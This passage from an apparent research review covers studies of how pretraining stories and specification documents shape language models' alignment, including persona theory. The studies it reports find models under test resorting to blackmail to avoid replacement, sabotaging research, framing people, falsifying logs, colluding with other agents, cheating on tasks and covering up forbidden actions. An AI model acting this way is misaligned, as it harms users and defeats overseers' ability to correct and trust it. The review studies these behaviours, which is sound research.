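The loss can therefore affect a model's dispositions as well as its abilities. But all of these methods are variants of next-token prediction, and the models were tiny by current standards. The gender-bias test on the Ettin models weakly suggests that masked prediction might matter too. A more direct experiment would train a masked model and a next-token model on each of Tice and colleagues' four versions of the data. Those eight models would cost about $280,000, based on their estimate of $35,000 for each of their own models.

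## Tests on AI companies' own models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether the effect of Tice and colleagues' invented stories about AI would survive reasoning training in one of the company's own models. It reports that the stories changed the model's answers to similar questions, but had little consistent effect in conversations and none on average when the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

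### The same stories in a larger model

The team started with an ordinarily pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one version on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action, and another on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the misaligned one. A third version received neither kind of training. The documents imitate news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and other genres, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative. In one, an AI called Astra monitors another AI's code and chooses honesty over deception.

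The researchers then trained all three versions on example answers and with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. They left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the stories. The finished models did about equally well on difficult science and programming tests, so differences in ability shouldn't explain the results.

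| Tests | Aligned against misaligned stories | Compared with no stories |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned stories better | No stories in between |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, each better on one | Both at least as good on every test |
| Agent tests | Mixed, no significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

Even among the multiple-choice questions, the gap was smaller on the textbook questions, which are slightly less like the stories. The chat tests covered a wider range of behaviour, including whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules for its models and whether it deceived users in conversations from real ChatGPT traffic. The aligned stories gave a better result on a blackmail test, in which the model could use a threat to avoid being replaced, but the misaligned stories did better on a test of concern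 for human wellbeing, which poses difficult trade-offs in twelve fields such as health and law.

Some of the agent tests measured secret rule-breaking. Others used impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The model trained on aligned stories did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with another agent, but worst on one that involved verifying a long document. In both the chat and agent tests, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the choice of stories did.

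OpenAI has no firm explanation for why stories about misaligned AI sometimes helped. It suggests that they may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it needs less reinforcement learning to learn good behaviour. That would resemble the finding that text from 4chan made a model's toxicity easier to correct. But this reinforcement learning had no safety component, so it is unclear what would have taught the good behaviour, although scores on every chat test except blackmail did improve during it. The stories may also have made the models better at recognising tests, which could raise scores without improving behaviour elsewhere. Some of the reversals may be chance, since the team trained each version only once.

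### Explaining the difference from the from-scratch result

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On the questions they shared, the stories affected the models in the same direction, though the differences were smaller in OpenAI's model. The effect faded in the chat and agent tests, which the earlier study did not include.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
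| Amount of stories | About 1% of the training text, or a tenth as much in late versions | 340 million tokens |
| Timing | Throughout training, or only late | After pretraining |
| Post-training | Example conversations and preference pairs, partly about safety | Examples and reinforcement learning on reasoning, with no safety training |
| Main tests | Choices between two actions | The same choices, plus chat and agent tests |

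Late timing alone probably isn't the reason. Tice and colleagues' midtraining-only models trained on about 500 million tokens of stories, not much more than the 340 million tokens OpenAI used, and a large gap remained after post-training. However, the stories were about 0.09% of all the text those models trained on. If OpenAI's model had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible but invented figure, its 340 million would be only about 0.003%. Neither experiment shows whether the share or the absolute amount matters more.

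The gap may also have been smaller because the models were different. All three of OpenAI's versions chose the aligned action far more often than the from-scratch models did, which left less room for the stories to have an effect. They also reasoned before answering, which probably made the aligned action even easier to spot.

The effect of post-training is harder to judge. Reasoning training may have weakened what the model learned from the stories. But leaving out safety training should have made any remaining differences easier to see, unless the stories work mainly by making safety training more effective.

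I think the tests probably explain the different results best, because OpenAI's experiment varied them while keeping the models the same. Its three models differed on questions close to the stories but, on average, not on agent tasks. Tice and colleagues might have found the same pattern if they had tested agent tasks, although their models may have been too weak for long ones. To find out whether safety training matters, OpenAI could give its three models identical safety training and compare them again.

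### Documents that change what fine-tuning teaches

Two months later, a team at Anthropic published evidence that fine-tuning and training on documents work much better together than separately. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that examples of good behaviour can fit several principles. A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie might generalise to preferring affordable things, American things, or only cream cheese.

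The team wrote two specifications, which are documents describing how a model should behave. One attributed the cheese preferences to a love of affordability and the other to a love of America. The team trained two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B base model, each on synthetic documents discussing one of the specifications, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first model came to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held across four random seeds. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

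The same method reduced much more serious misbehaviour. In the main test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The test was quite unlike the fine-tuning examples, which were short conversations without tools. The table shows how often two of Alibaba's open models misbehaved.

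| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

When trained on 41 million tokens of the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed only about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach the same rate of misbehaviour as it did without them. Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many when the examples included written reasoning and about a sixtieth as many when they didn't.

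However, fine-tuning alone also brought Qwen3-32B close to zero when it used up to 80,000 examples containing written reasoning, so the test could no longer distinguish the methods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage might not last through heavy reasoning training, which is what OpenAI tested.

The content of the documents also matters. When they only stated five rules, models sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful acts. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% when the team added detailed subrules, and 2% when the team instead explained the reasons for the rules.

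These results offer one explanation for the weak effect OpenAI found in realistic settings. Li and colleagues' documents had far less effect without fine-tuning on matching examples, and OpenAI's models received no such examples. But the documents also differed, since OpenAI used stories about AIs choosing between two actions, whereas Li and colleagues used documents about how the model itself should behave and why.

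### Teaching Claude reasons

Anthropic has used related methods on its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. The team concluded that most of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, so when the models acted as agents in unfamiliar situations, they relied on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. The team favoured this explanation over the possibility that post-training had accidentally rewarded blackmail.

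To see which training would correct harmful behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, researchers fine-tuned it on several datasets and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
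| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In every example behind the second row, the AI refused a temptation very similar to the one in the test, yet this training helped only a little. The data in the last row look much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. That small dataset did as well as one 28 times larger and gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Its quality depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

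The team also trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, before fine-tuning them on general conversations. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI staying calm in ordinary but difficult conversations.

This advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning, while most of the effect of OpenAI's stories apparently did not. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating. Their result shows that documents and safety training can reinforce each other, but not that the documents' effect would last through training with other aims.

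Adding good stories reduced misbehaviour, but this is only partial evidence that pretraining caused the original problem, because the stories might have helped whatever the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name. A more direct test would be to remove the stories about dangerous AI from pretraining and repeat the blackmail scenario.

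Performance on the scenarios can also be misleading. After training on dilemmas like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, warned more generally in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The recent misbehaviour he lists, by Claude and other AI systems, includes attempts to cover up forbidden actions and attacks on real people's computer systems. His warning is a judgement about the company's experience and not a controlled result, but it is a good reason not to infer too much from a 1% rate on three kinds of scenario.

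### Does post-training choose a character?

The idea that a model falls back on AI characters from its pretraining is part of a broader theory, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out in *The Persona Selection Model* but don't claim to have invented. According to the theory, a base model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a response would make the Assistant more like the sort of character who gives that response.

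This would explain emergent misalignment, for example after fine-tuning on insecure code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a 98% probability to the Assistant being careful and 2% to it being malicious. A careful character inserts a security flaw without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of such a flaw, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flaw}) = \frac{0.02\times0.5}{0.02\times0.5+0.98\times0.01}\approx 0.51$$

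If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might supply it 90% of the time, and the probability would stay at 2%. This fits experiments in which models trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that explicitly ask for it, don't become broadly misaligned.

Studies of models' internal representations also support the theory. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a feature that controls this kind of broad misalignment also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

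Some behaviour fits this theory less well. Strange strings of symbols can make an assistant obey harmful requests, and models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model imitating the Assistant badly. They may be right, but a theory that can explain any unhumanlike behaviour as faulty imitation is hard to refute.

A coin-flip test is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. The researchers wrote a user's message promising a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. In one example, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to come from another character, the user.

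Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. At one extreme, the language model only simulates the Assistant, so understanding that character would be enough to predict what the system does. At the other, the language model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals. Reinforcement learning alone can train networks with random starting weights to pursue goals in chess and Go, so goals needn't come from a character in the pretraining text. The researchers didn't find the theory less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think much more post-training could weaken it.

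A reader's comment on *The persona selection model*, posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that reinforcement learning will have a much larger effect once it uses more computation than pretraining. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the persona theory to three common alignment methods and notes that its answers all depend on how much of the model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. If the character explains most of it, text that shapes the character could be a powerful safety tool, but if not, a well-behaved Assistant might be poor evidence about the whole system. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, which could help researchers rely less on such arguments.

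### Where Gemini's habits come from

In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers fine-tuned the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the company's usual examples, but left out the reinforcement learning that normally follows. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the released versions on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat and 50,000 real user prompts. Most safety-relevant behaviour in these models therefore seems to come from pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, though the experiment doesn't separate the contributions of those two stages.

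Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) examines three of Gemini's habits: blackmailing in a contrived scenario, doubting that the year is 2026, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. The team fine-tuned the same Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data and changed only the source of the responses.

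The new model blackmailed and doubted the date when fine-tuned on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did neither when fine-tuned on the original Olmo responses, which came from other companies' models. Pretraining therefore hadn't fixed these two habits in place. Distress fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model had written the responses, but it was still clearly higher than in Olmo's own base model after the same fine-tuning, a difference that may come from pretraining.

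The three habits behaved differently. This is evidence against a simple version of the persona theory, in which the model learns a single "Gemini" character in pretraining and fine-tuning brings out all its traits together. More flexible versions could still be true. For example, the model might infer from the whole set of responses what sort of assistant would have written them, and pick up habits that few of the responses show.

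That could help explain why deleting bad examples worked so poorly. For 540 prompts, at least one model's response involved role-play. Using Gemini's responses for only those prompts, and Olmo's for the rest, was enough to produce blackmail, while the reverse prevented it. But dropping the 540 prompts and keeping Gemini's other responses had almost no effect. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to treat the scenario as role-play, which is close to Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for Claude.

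Even so, the habits may have begun in pretraining. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses that transferred them, and the experiment doesn't trace where Gemini's own habits came from. It shows only how a habit can pass from one model to another through fine-tuning data.

### Traces of next-token prediction in finished models

Researchers without access to a company's training process can only observe its finished models. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on rare variants of them. They tested several language models and confirmed both predictions.

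McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving each letter 13 places turns "plot" into "cybg", and the same rule decodes every message, however improbable the text. Yet o1-preview decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and 47% when it was highly improbable.

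Bayes' rule offers one way to understand this. The odds that the model chooses the right answer over a wrong one depend on both the coded message and how common the two answers are:

$$\frac{p(\text{right}\mid\text{message})}{p(\text{wrong}\mid\text{message})} = \frac{p(\text{message}\mid\text{right})}{p(\text{message}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the model's rough decoding favours the right answer by 4 to 1, but the wrong answer is ten times as common in ordinary text. The odds of the right answer are then 0.4 to 1, so the model is right only 29% of the time. If reasoning training improves the decoding so that it favours the right answer by 99 to 1, the model is right 91% of the time. Better reasoning can therefore greatly reduce the effect of text probability without removing it.

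McCoy and colleagues found roughly this for common and rare tasks. Earlier models, for example, were much worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first. The reasoning model scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens with second letters. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", it was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The model was released in September 2024, so these figures aren't a guide to the accuracy of current models, which can often run a few lines of code to decode such a message.

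The researchers deserve credit for predicting these errors from the training objective before looking for them. But the errors don't show that next-token prediction in particular was responsible. A model trained to fill gaps in the same text would also learn which phrases are common and get less practice at rare tasks, so the text itself could produce both effects under either objective. The reversal curse is more specific evidence because it depends on the order in which the model predicts tokens.

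Comparing o1-preview with earlier models doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because o1-preview probably also differed from them in data, size and post-training. McCoy and colleagues could only infer that its training had included next-word prediction. The experiments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't isolate the effect either, because none of them varied the pretraining loss. Doing so would take a closely matched pair such as the Ettin models. Researchers could fine-tune both models on the same decoding tasks and see whether one loses more accuracy than the other when the correct answer is improbable.
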